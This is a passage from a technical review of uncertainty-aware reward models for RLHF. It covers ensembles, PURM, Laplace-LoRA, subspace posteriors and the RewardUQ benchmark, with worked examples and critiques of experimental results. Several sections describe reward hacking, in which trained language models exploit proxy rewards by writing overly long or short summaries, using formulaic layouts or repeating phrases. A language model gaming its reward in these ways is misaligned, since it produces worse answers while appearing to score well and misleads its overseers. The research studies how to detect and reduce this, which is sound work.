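| Sound | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 | 1.86 |
| Fools one member | 6.0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Fools every member | 3.1, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 | 2.94 |

The mean ranks the answer that one member overrates above the sound answer. The other three rules correct this, but none of them helps with the answer that every member overrates. The two penalties also respond differently to the arbitrary scale of the rewards. Doubling every score doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so a variance weight that suits one reward model may be far too strong for another.

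### What the tests of 2022 and 2023 found

Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement among the members of an ensemble shows where a reward model is wrong. They used language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. In one experiment, they selected 4,096 comparisons for training, each time taking whichever of 16 random candidates a selection rule rated most informative. None of the rules, including two based on ensembles, clearly beat choosing at random.

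In another experiment, Gleave and Irving trained a model on the full dataset and used it to label the data, so they knew the correct preference probabilities. They measured the rank correlation between how much the ensemble's members disagreed on each comparison and the ensemble's error on it. The correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36, the highest they found, with 42. Resampling the data made no significant difference. They suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

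Even a perfect posterior would not give a correlation close to 1, because a wide posterior sometimes has its centre near the truth by chance. If the correct spread at about two thirds of the points were within a factor of 1.6 of its typical value, the correlation would be only about 0.4. The ensembles' failure to choose useful comparisons is therefore clearer evidence against them than these low correlations. The averaged predictions were well calibrated, so the total uncertainty was about right, even though disagreement among the ensemble members was a poor guide to the epistemic part.

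In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether ensembles prevent reward hacking, in which a language model learns to score well without giving better answers. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labelled answers to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. They trained five much smaller reward models with different seeds and compared the mean of their scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

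They optimised against these rewards in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers (up to 12,500 here) and keeps the one with the highest reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, changes the language model itself. Engineers usually combine PPO with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's answers diverge from the original model's.

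In best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over single reward models with clean labels and about 75% with flipped labels. These percentages depend on the gold model's zero point, which is arbitrary, so the shape of the curves is better evidence. With flipped labels, the gold score eventually fell as n grew when the ensemble used the mean reward, but not when it used the minimum or the variance penalty. In PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced reward hacking, and prevented it when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent it, which noticeably lowered the final score.

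This design favours ensembles in one respect, because their members can go wrong by learning imperfectly but not by faithfully learning a human bias. The gold model both labels the data and scores the result, so any quirk in its preferences counts as true quality. The labels are flipped at random, whereas human labellers' biases are systematic.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human comparisons for two of their three tasks, writing summaries and giving helpful answers, and on labels of factual consistency for the third. They also varied the pretraining, which takes a lot of compute. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

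On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. Yet on the summary and helpfulness tasks, two models with different pretraining ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time. Reinforcement learning widened these disagreements. Reward models with the same pretraining also tended to overrate each other's top answers, which supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion.

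They then trained language models against ensembles of five reward models, combining the scores by taking the mean, the median, the mean minus the standard deviation, or the minimum. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model and a separate language model. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining did best. The minimum was generally worse than the other rules, although it had done well in the tests by Coste and colleagues.

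Reward hacking remained because all the ensemble members shared some errors. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and those trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts. Members pretrained with different seeds still share the same human comparisons and pretraining text, so a pattern in either can mislead all of them. Optimisation then favours outputs with that pattern, and the members' agreement makes those outputs look safe.

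Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need or used them as a baseline. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) partly trains one reward model with about 2 billion parameters and then attaches nine more reward heads, so its ten members share this partial training as well as their pretraining. It measures the variance of the preferred answer's score across the members. Unless each member's scores are centred, that variance includes differences in the members' overall score levels, which do not affect any preference.

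### The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model

An ensemble of five costs about five times as much as one model. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, instead train a single network (PURM) that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer's reward. The model treats the two rewards as independent normal variables and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over both:

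P(A preferred to B) = ∫∫ σ(r_A − r_B) N(r_A; μ_A, s_A²) N(r_B; μ_B, s_B²) dr_A dr_B.

Only the gap z = r_A − r_B matters, and the difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, so this simplifies to

P(A preferred to B) = ∫ σ(z) N(z; μ_A − μ_B, s_A² + s_B²) dz.

A Gaussian process with a logistic likelihood leads to the same integral, but its variance for the gap between two rewards also includes their covariance, which PURM assumes to be zero.

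Training goes as follows:

1. The network computes μ and the logarithm of s for both answers in a comparison.
2. The program draws random gaps z = (μ_A − μ_B) + √(s_A² + s_B²) × ε, where ε is a standard normal random number.
3. It averages σ(z) over the draws to estimate the probability of the person's choice.
4. It adjusts the network to raise the logarithm of that probability. Writing z in terms of ε lets it calculate how a small change in μ or s would affect the result.

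A smaller s raises the probability of the choice when the chosen answer has the higher mean, and a larger s raises it when the chosen answer has the lower mean. Sun and colleagues interpret this as the model becoming more confident when it is right and less confident when it is wrong.

They do not penalise s directly when they train a language model. They compute the overlap between an answer's reward distribution and those of many other answers, average it to get u, and use μ − 10u as the reward. For two normal distributions the overlap, called the Bhattacharyya coefficient, is

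√(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²))).

It is 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they separate.

The reward models had 8 billion parameters and learned from four public preference datasets. Sun and colleagues tested their accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, and then used each reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter language model with PPO. GPT-4o-mini judged the language model's answers against GPT-4o's. Before PPO, the language model won 14.6% of the time.

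| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | Highest win rate | Training step at the highest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Bradley-Terry model | 82.9% | 49.1% | 640 |
| Ensemble of five, mean | 84.8% | 47.0% | 896 |
| Ensemble of five, minimum | 82.4% | 50.3% | 896 |
| Ensemble of five, mean − ½ variance | 84.0% | 47.8% | 896 |
| PURM | 84.2% | 54.7% | 960 |

The ensembles delayed the decline in win rate but barely changed its peak, a weaker result than Coste and colleagues reported. PURM reached a higher peak. Without the penalty, it did about as well as the single Bradley-Terry model, so the penalty accounts for most of the gain. Penalising s instead of u worked less well, as did sampling the reward from the distribution. The table does not include variation between training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference would replicate.

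### Is the variance epistemic or aleatoric?

Sun and colleagues use their uncertainty measure for both noise in labels and unfamiliar answers. *RewardUQ* classifies models that output a mean and a variance as capturing aleatoric uncertainty (the label noise), and the way PURM is trained mostly supports this.

PURM keeps one set of network weights, fitted by maximum likelihood. If people remain divided however many of them answer, s can stay large forever, while one comparison that the model fits correctly is enough to push s down. A posterior instead narrows gradually as answers accumulate. With the standard normal priors used earlier, one answer reduces the standard deviation of the gap only from 1.41 to 1.21. PURM's training objective also doesn't raise s for kinds of answer that the network has never seen, so its value there is an extrapolation.

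A single pair of answers cannot separate s from the mean gap, because a small, certain gap can give the same probability as a larger, uncertain one, as in the Gaussian-process examples. Only patterns across many answers can distinguish the two cases.

The epistemic reading is also plausible. Each answer might have one fixed reward that the network cannot infer from the text, and s could describe the uncertainty about that reward. More comparisons of the answer would then reduce the uncertainty. The two readings make different predictions when two people judge the same pair. For a mean gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, both people would pick the answer with the higher mean reward 66% of the time if the reward is fixed but unknown, and 60% if each person's judgement is a fresh draw. PURM's training objective multiplies together a separate integral for each comparison, which assumes fresh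 draws. A dataset with only one label per pair cannot test that assumption.

The experiments do not settle the question because they measure overlap, which depends on the means as well as on s. Sun and colleagues flipped a growing share of the training labels and found that u rose until half were flipped and then fell. But when half the labels are wrong, no answer wins consistently, so the mean scores move closer together and the distributions overlap more even if s never changes. An ordinary reward model with a fixed s should show the same pattern. The ensemble's standard deviation did not show it. Sun and colleagues count this against the ensemble's standard deviation, but a measure of epistemic uncertainty need not track label noise.

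They also found more overlap on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese datasets than on familiar chat data. That could be because s is larger, or because scores lie closer together within each specialised dataset. These overlaps are also between answers to different prompts, and the comparisons never determined how the scores of such answers relate to each other.

The overlap penalty can also work against caution. In a constructed example, all the stored answers have a mean of 0 and an s of 1. The table gives the penalised reward for three new answers.

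| New answer: μ, s | Overlap | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1.00 | −10.0 |
| 0, 3 | 0.77 | −7.7 |
| 4, 1 | 0.14 | 2.6 |

An answer with a wider distribution gets a smaller penalty than an otherwise identical one. An answer with an unusually high score gets the smallest penalty, even though reward hacking is most likely at such scores. Sun and colleagues intend this, because they regard a distribution far from the others as fairly certain. PURM's higher win rate may therefore come partly from increasing the differences between scores and not from avoiding uncertain answers.

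*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the normal distribution with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The probability of preferring A is the chance that A's rating exceeds B's. The paper interprets a wide distribution as low model confidence and one with several peaks as disagreement between annotators. Its training objective has the same limitation as PURM's, because even with a single comparison it rewards moving all the probability for the chosen answer to the top of the scale.

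### Unequal weights on the members

Averaging an ensemble gives each member the same weight, even if some are known to be unreliable. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, instead learn weights that vary with the input. Their process reward model, BayesianPRM, scores each step of a solution by the probability that the final answer will be correct. It learns from the correctness of answers, not from human preferences, but the same weighting could apply to a preference ensemble.

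Several reward heads share one language model. Each head includes a fixed random network, which keeps the heads from becoming identical, much as the random prior draws do in the exact method above. The training data record how many of several attempts to finish a partial solution succeeded. The weights then come from two steps:

1. A head's weight is proportional to the binomial probability that it gave to the recorded number of successes. New problems have no such record, so a second network learns to predict the weights, using held-out data.
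2. The program multiplies each weight by exp(−r/β), where r is the head's prediction, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. This favours the heads with the lowest predictions.

Suppose three heads predict 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and 11 of 16 attempts succeed. The plain average of the predictions is 0.70. Step 1 weights the heads 0.23, 0.72 and 0.05, which lowers the average to 0.66. With β = 0.2, step 2 lowers it further to 0.61.

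Step 1 resembles importance weighting, but its weights vary between problems, so they indicate which head to trust on each problem. A posterior over parameters would give each head one weight for all problems. Step 2 adds no evidence. Qiao and colleagues include it because the attempts in the training data often come from a stronger model than the one in use, which makes the predicted chances of success too high. But all the heads are trained on the same attempts, so they share this bias, and their disagreement does not show how large it is.

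On four benchmarks of questions about images, the method's average Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) was 0.173, compared with 0.209 for a single standard model. When the models chose the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy was 56.5% with the method and 55.0% with the single model. Removing either step lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points on each benchmark, the same range as the standard deviations across three training seeds. Each of these tests kept the other step, so neither measured how much the method improves on a plain average of the same heads.

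### An exponential average of the rewards

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that connects the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. They imagine an adversary who replaces the reward distribution p with a worse one, Q, but pays a cost of β times the KL divergence between them, a measure of how far Q departs from p. The adversary does best by multiplying p by exp(−r/β), just as in step 2 of BayesianPRM. The average reward under Q plus the adversary's cost is then

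−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the expectation is over p. BayesianPRM leaves out the cost, so it gives a lower value: 0.61 in the example above, compared with 0.64.

When β is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the formula gives the minimum. If p is normal with mean μ and variance s², the result is exactly μ − s²/(2β), which is the mean minus a variance penalty. For other distributions, this penalty is only an approximation and can be too harsh. With β = 1, the earlier answer that fooled one member has an exponential average of 1.72, but the variance penalty lowers its score to 0.78, below the lowest member's score of 1.5.

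Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, because the distribution's shape is hard to estimate from so few members. Even the variance estimate is imprecise, with a relative standard error of about 71% for five members.

They also suggest using the KL penalty's coefficient as β, so the variance penalty wouldn't need separate tuning. The paper has no experiments, and the earlier results suggest that this default may penalize variance too heavily. With the KL coefficient of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues in PPO, the weight on the variance would be 50, whereas a weight of 0.5 worked best in their best-of-n tests. Hahami and colleagues allow the two coefficients to differ, and suggest that tuned weights may compensate for badly calibrated variances.

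The formula also does not show that uncertainty should lower the reward. If the goal is to maximise expected reward minus the KL penalty, only the posterior mean matters. A different Bayesian derivation in the same paper reverses both signs, so uncertainty raises the reward. Penalising uncertainty is therefore a separate choice, which makes sense if engineers expect the posterior to be wrong in ways that optimisation will exploit.

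Applying any of these cautious rules to each answer separately can discard useful information. Suppose one member scores three answers (2, 0, 0.5) and another scores them (0, 2, 0.5). The minimum rule chooses the third answer, which both members score 0.5. Giving the first two answers equally often would average 1 under both members. The minimum rule rates each of those answers 0 because it takes the lowest score for each separately, although neither member scores both of them low.

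## Gaussian posteriors for language-model reward models

Each member added to an ensemble requires another training run and tends to make the same errors as the others. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) instead train one reward model in the ordinary way, then measure how far its weights could move before the comparisons became much less probable. This gives a normal (Gaussian) posterior over the weights, which they convert into a variance for every reward.

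### The Laplace approximation

The method is the Laplace approximation, which Chu and Ghahramani used for the rewards in a Gaussian process. Here it applies to the weights θ of a network. Let L(θ) be the logarithm of the product of the prior and the likelihood.

1. Training finds the MAP weights θ*, where L is highest.
2. The slope of L is zero at the peak, so a second-order Taylor expansion there has no linear term: L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) − ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*). The curvature H is the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ*, with the sign reversed.
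3. Taking the exponential of both sides gives a normal distribution with mean θ* and covariance Σ = H⁻¹.

A sharp peak therefore means a small variance. In the three-to-one example, the gap between A and B has its mode at 0.68, where the model gives A a probability p of 0.66. Each of the four answers adds p(1 − p) to the curvature and the prior adds 0.5, for a total of 1.39. The approximate standard deviation is 1/√1.39 = 0.85, compared with an exact value of 0.89.

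For a reward model, let g be the gradient of a reward, meaning how much the reward changes per small change in each weight. If the prior has variance 1/λ for every weight, the curvature is approximately

H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) (g_A − g_B)(g_A − g_B)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the comparisons. A comparison narrows the posterior only in the direction g_A − g_B, and hardly at all if the model was already nearly certain of the answer. The corresponding formula in Yang and colleagues has the wrong sign on λ. Taken literally, it would give a variance of −1/λ in any direction that the comparisons don't cover, so it is presumably a misprint.

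The derivation also assumes that training stops at the peak of the posterior. Yang and colleagues list a weight decay of zero for their reward model, so they trained it without a penalty on squared weights, towards the maximum-likelihood fit rather than the posterior peak. The prior therefore affects the width of their normal distribution but not its centre.

### Low-rank adapters

The reward model in this study has 70 million weights, so a full covariance matrix would have about 5 × 10¹⁵ entries. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune language models, greatly reduces the number of weights the covariance matrix has to cover. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W is 512 by 512 and the adapter has rank 8, the rank that Yang and colleagues use, then B and A together have 8,192 weights, compared with 262,144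 in W.

Laplace-LoRA applies the Laplace approximation only to the LoRA matrices B and A and treats the pretrained weights as certain. It runs after ordinary training and leaves the best estimate of each reward unchanged.

To get from weights to rewards, Yang and colleagues replace the network with a straight-line approximation around θ*:

r(θ) ≈ r(θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*).

A weighted sum of jointly normal variables is normal, so the reward is normal with mean r(θ*) and variance gᵀΣg. An alternative is to sample weights and run the network with each sample, but the paper cites earlier work in which the linear version usually predicted better.

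Replacing g with g_A − g_B in the same formula gives the variance of a reward gap. Yang and colleagues use the variance of each answer's own reward, which includes any uncertainty about the overall level of rewards for that prompt.

### Choosing among n answers

Yang and colleagues use the variance to choose an answer in best-of-n sampling. They test two scores, the reward minus k times its standard deviation and the reward minus k times its variance. (The paper swaps the subscripts on these two formulas.) In a constructed example with k = 1, selecting by the plain reward and by each of the two penalised scores gives three different answers.

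| Answer | Reward | Standard deviation | Reward − standard deviation | Reward − variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | **1.90** | 1.99 |
| B | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.80 | **2.04** |
| C | **3.5** | 2.0 | 1.50 | −0.50 |

Squaring shrinks standard deviations below 1 and enlarges those above 1, so under the variance penalty B scores highest despite its moderate uncertainty, and C is ruled out. If k falls to 0.5, C scores highest under the standard-deviation penalty, while B still scores highest under the variance penalty.

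With a normal posterior, the reward minus k standard deviations is a quantile. Setting k = 1.64 gives the 5% quantile, the level Brown and colleagues reported for Atari policies. Yang and colleagues try k = 1, 3, 5 and 10, and values up to 30 in an appendix. At k = 3 the score is already the 0.1% quantile, so the larger values are better understood as tuning choices than as statements of probability.

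Uncertainty about the overall reward level can distort the standard-deviation penalty. Suppose the level shared by all answers to this prompt has a variance of 4, independent of the differences between answers. Every variance rises by 4, which lowers all three variance-penalised scores equally, so B still scores highest. The standard deviations become 2.00, 2.09 and 2.83 for A, B and C. Under the standard-deviation penalty, C now scores highest, with 0.67 against 0.31 for B and 0.00 for A, even though the shared level is irrelevant to the choice. Measuring each reward relative to one reference answer would remove that level.

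### The 2024 experiment

The test follows the design of Coste and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model generated the answers, and the gold model labelled pairs of them to train the 70-million-parameter proxy. Yang and colleagues then generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, used the proxy to choose among them, and scored the chosen answers with the gold model.

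With the plain reward, the gold score eventually fell as n grew. Both penalties gave considerably better gold scores, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at smaller n. An ensemble also clearly outperformed the single plain model, and adding Laplace variances to the ensemble improved it further. The paper reports these results only as curves, and the models were small even for 2024.

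Very large values of k hurt results more with the standard-deviation penalty than with the variance penalty. This may be weak evidence of which penalty is more robust, because if most standard deviations were well below 1, the same k produced a weaker penalty when it multiplied the variance.

The penalty's effect on the proxy scores grows with n, which Yang and colleagues also see as promising. But if the curves show the unpenalised reward of the chosen answer, a random penalty's effect would grow with n too. For example, if rewards and penalties are independent normal variables with equal spread, the penalty lowers the average reward of the chosen answer by 0.45 standard deviations at n = 10 and by 1.14 at n = 12,500. A random penalty would also steer the choice away from extreme proxy scores, where reward hacking is worst. Repeating the experiment with the variances shuffled among the answers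 to each prompt would show how much of the benefit depends on the variances being right.

The paper's conclusion extends the claim to reinforcement learning, stating that the method reached the highest gold reward without a KL penalty, but the paper presents no results for this. In its illustration of over-optimisation, an over-trained language model was asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community and produced long repetitions of phrases such as "ensure compliance and ensure quality". The proxy scored this answer 7.1 and the gold model scored it −0.9. The paper doesn't give the Laplace variance for the answer, which would have shown how uncertain the proxy was about its score.

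### A last layer or a subspace

Later work has made different choices about which parameters to treat as uncertain. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain. There are about 512 of them, few enough to compute the curvature exactly. But training adjusts about 6 million weights, so the posterior leaves out uncertainty about nearly all of them.

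The program uses the uncertainty to decide which answers a person should compare. It draws one sample from the posterior and takes the answer with the highest reward under that sample. It then picks a rival based on how likely the rival is to win and how much that predicted probability varies across the posterior. The setting α controls the balance between the two, from 0, where only the variance counts, to 1, where only the chance of winning counts.

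The language-model experiment again used a 70-million-parameter model, and another reward model, PairRM, provided the preference judgments in place of a human. The table gives accuracy on test pairs.

| Method | 1,400 comparisons, mean of three runs | 3,500 comparisons, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.561 | 0.549 |
| α = 0 (variance only) | 0.596 | 0.587 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| α = 1 (strength only) | 0.593 | 0.635 |

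Choosing pairs helped, but seeking variance did not help more than seeking strong rivals. In the larger test, seeking variance did worst of the Bayesian settings. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration matters less once the model has more data. The experiment didn't test picking strong rivals without a posterior, so it can't separate the benefit of using uncertainty from the benefit of comparing good answers.

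*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Bıyık, 2026) represents uncertainty across the whole network, but only in 200 directions. Its method, PreferenceEKF, writes the weights as θ = Az + θ*, where A is a fixed matrix and z has 200 coordinates, and computes a posterior over z alone. To build A, Zhou and Bıyık train the network on eight comparisons, save 200 of the weight vectors from training, and take the main directions in which those vectors vary.

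An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects, updates this posterior after each answer. Let p be the predicted probability of a preference, h its gradient with respect to z, and y the answer (1 or 0). In the one-output case, the filter computes

K = Σh / (hᵀΣh + V), then adds K(y − p) to the mean and subtracts KhᵀΣ from the covariance.

The update is large when the answer is surprising and the relevant direction is still uncertain. After each update, the filter can discard the answer, whereas the competing methods retrain on all the answers so far.

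The constant V is the assumed variance of an answer. Zhou and Bıyık set it to 0.07, although a yes-or-no answer with a probability of 50% has a variance of 0.25. One answer to such a question therefore narrows the posterior as much as 3.6 answers should under the Bradley-Terry model. They report that performance is sensitive to V and to the filter's other noise settings, so the posterior spread depends heavily on tuning.

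They tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, using networks with two 64-unit layers. In each run, a simulated person gave noisy answers to 60 questions. The first column of numbers below is PreferenceEKF's lead in average test log-likelihood over a run.

| Compared with | Lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.05 | < 0.001 |
| Dropout | 0.25 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation, whole network | 0.21 | < 0.001 |
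| MCMC on the last layer | 0.01 | 0.064 |

PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes, compared with 355 for the Laplace approximation and 780 for last-layer MCMC. PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC performed almost equally, which suggests that thorough sampling of the last layer alone may be enough for small networks. The poor Laplace result is not necessarily evidence against Yang and colleagues' method, because Zhou and Bıyık sampled weights from the Laplace posterior instead of using the linear approximation.

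Choosing questions by expected information gain instead of at random improved PreferenceEKF by only 0.01 (p = 0.077), but improved the ensemble by 0.12. Zhou and Bıyık also tested calibration, on one task with three seeds. PreferenceEKF had the lowest average difference between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies of any method, and the second-lowest Brier score. They say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size of a language model.

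### A posterior that is not Gaussian

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) does not use the normal distribution. Its model describes each answer by 1,024 non-negative factors, and the reward is a weighted sum of these factors, with non-negative weights. The probability distribution over the factors is intended to capture aleatoric uncertainty, and the one over the weights is intended to capture epistemic uncertainty. The language model that produces the factors remains a point estimate.

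Variational inference fits these distributions by searching a family of simple distributions, here the Weibull family, for the one closest to the posterior. Weibull distributions cover only positive values and can be skewed. Training maximises the expected log-likelihood minus η times the KL divergence from the prior.

The size of η affects what the distributions mean. Because the training loss averages over comparisons, Bayes' rule requires an η of 1/40,000, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, for the shared weights when there are 40,000 comparisons. Duan and colleagues use 10⁻⁵, which is fairly close. But they use the same value for each answer's factors, where Bayes' rule requires a far larger one because each answer appears in so few comparisons. The prior therefore barely constrains those factors, and their spread is not strictly a posterior spread.

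The accuracy gains are large for weak models and small for strong ones. With 40,000 comparisons, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 64.5% to 72.5% for a reward model based on Gemma 2B, and from 75.7% to 79.7% for one based on the newer Gemma 2 2B. For an 8-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.6%. On a set of pairs where the worse answer is deliberately longer, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

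Duan and colleagues also trained two language models against their reward model and measured accuracy on eight general benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points, but the individual scores in the same table give average gains of about 7.5 and 0.2. One trivia benchmark, on which accuracy rose from 33% to 72%, accounts for about two thirds of the 7.5-point gain. In a blind test on 50 pairs of answers, two human experts preferred the newly trained model 51% of the time and the original 31% of the time.

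These comparisons test the whole design, which also forces most factors towards zero. That alone could reduce the influence of length, even if the posterior spread contributed nothing. Testing a version with the same factors but point estimates would show whether the spread helps.

| Study | Uncertain parameters | Treated as certain | Use of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | LoRA adapters | Pretrained weights | Penalty on the reward |
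| Cercola and colleagues | About 512 last-layer weights | All earlier layers | Choice of comparisons |
| Zhou and Bıyık | 200 directions | All other directions | Choice of comparisons |
| Duan and colleagues | Factors of each answer, 1,024 shared weights | Language model | Part of training |

### Does the variance rise away from the training data?

Yang and colleagues justify their penalties by claiming that a Bayesian reward model is more uncertain about answers unlike its training data. The formula gᵀΣg doesn't guarantee this, because it contains no measure of distance from that data. In a hypothetical example, a model has two weights, each with a prior standard deviation of 1. A hundred comparisons involve only the first weight, and people split evenly on them. The variance of the first weight falls to 1/26, and the variance of the second stays at 1.

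| New answer | Gradient | Standard deviation of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles the training answers | (1, 0) | 0.20 |
| Differs in a way the comparisons never covered | (0, 1) | 1.00 |
| Differs in the same way, but the reward barely responds | (0, 0.1) | 0.10 |
| Extreme version of the training answers | (5, 0) | 0.98 |

The second and fourth answers fit the claim. The third is unfamiliar but gets a smaller standard deviation than the familiar one, because the reward at θ* hardly depends on its unfamiliar features. If a network has learned a reward that hardly depends on some flaw, it will assign low uncertainty to answers with that flaw.

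With 10,000 comparisons, the fourth answer's standard deviation falls to 0.10. If labellers tend to favour longer answers, a large dataset can therefore make an absurdly long answer's high reward look well established. Language models also usually normalise the features that enter the last layer, which keeps the norm of the feature vector roughly constant, so the variance from a posterior on that layer cannot rise above a ceiling set by the prior.

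The straight-line approximation can also miss uncertainty close to θ*. Suppose a unit outputs u if u is positive and 0 otherwise, and the posterior for u has mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. At the mean, the unit is off and its slope is zero, so the approximation gives an output of 0 with no variance. The output's correct mean is 0.35 and its standard deviation is 0.55.

A more basic problem is that a neural network's posterior can have many peaks. Some are harmless. For instance, reversing the signs of both B and A in a LoRA adapter changes the weights but not the rewards. Other peaks represent different explanations of the data. In a constructed example, the answers that people preferred were both longer and better sourced. The posterior has two equally probable peaks, one where the model rewards sourcing and one where it rewards length. For a long answer without sources, the mean reward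 is 0 at the first peak and 4 at the second, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. Under the full posterior, the reward has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.02. A Laplace approximation at the first peak gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

Yang and colleagues generated 12.5 million answers, each with a proxy and a gold score, so they could have tested directly whether the proxy's errors, measured as gaps within each prompt, grew with the Laplace variance. They could also have tested the claim itself by plotting the variance against distance from the training answers.

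### What the fixed parameters hide

Treating a parameter as certain removes its contribution to the variance and can also make the remaining parameters look better known than they are. Suppose a reward depends on two weights, one in the last layer and one in an earlier layer, with independent priors of standard deviation 1, and the comparisons determine their sum exactly. Each weight then has a posterior standard deviation of 0.71. If the analyst fixes the earlier weight at its best estimate, the last-layer weight appears to be known exactly, so an answer whose reward depends only on that weight gets a standard deviation of 0 instead of 0.71.

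This matters most where training has changed the fixed part. Cercola and colleagues train about 12,000 weights for every one they treat as uncertain. The last-layer posterior in the Atari experiments had the same limit. PreferenceEKF has a similar limit, because by default its 200 directions come from training on eight comparisons. If later answers show that the network should change in some other direction, the filter can't make that change or report any uncertainty about it. Zhou and Bıyık found that random directions worked as well or better when there were enough of them, and using them would at least remove the dependence on those eight comparisons.

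Combining Laplace posteriors in an ensemble captures some of the uncertainty that a single peak misses, since each member has its own adapters and may settle at a different peak. But Yang and colleagues compute the variance of the members' average reward as if the members were independent, which ignores how much their rewards differ. If two members score an answer 0 and 4, each with a variance of 0.2, this formula gives a variance of 0.1. Treating the members as equally probable alternatives gives 4.2, of which 4 comes from their disagreement. Neither figure includes uncertainty about the pretrained weights.

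## RewardUQ: comparing uncertainty reports on the same test

The studies of ensembles and Laplace posteriors used different data and different rival methods, so their results are hard to compare. A group at ETH Zurich tried to fix this in *RewardUQ* (February 2026) by training four methods on the same human and synthetic comparisons and testing them all on RewardBench.

### Four methods and one benchmark

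Each method gives every answer a reward r and an uncertainty u, and reports the interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β is a constant the researchers choose.

| Method | What varies | Source of u | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks on one frozen language model | Standard deviation across heads | 32 billion parameters |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 LoRA adapters, each with its own linear head | Standard deviation across adapters | 4 billion |
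| Dropout on an implicit reward | 20 random dropout masks just before the output layer | Standard deviation across masks | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | Weights of one linear layer on a frozen language model | Laplace approximation | 32 billion |

The implicit reward in the third method comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. An answer's implicit reward is high if training made the answer more probable than it was under the original model. The reward also includes a term that depends only on the prompt, so this term cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt.

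The base models come from two families. Qwen 3 is a general-purpose series of models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2 consists of Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The ETH group trained each method on one of three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000).

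RewardUQ tuned the settings on UltraFeedback alone. Among the settings that met two calibration limits, it picked the one with the best ranking score, a measure designed for the study.

### Confident and unconfident predictions

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the answer people preferred gets the higher reward. It doesn't depend on u, so *RewardUQ* also classes a prediction as unconfident if the intervals of the two answers overlap. In the made-up examples in the table below, the person preferred A in every pair.

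| A's reward (interval) | B's reward (interval) | Predicted probability of A (bounds) | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (1.5 to 2.5) | 0.5 (0.0 to 1.0) | 0.82 (0.62 to 0.92) | Confident true |
| 1.0 (0.2 to 1.8) | 0.6 (0.0 to 1.2) | 0.60 (0.27 to 0.86) | Unconfident true |
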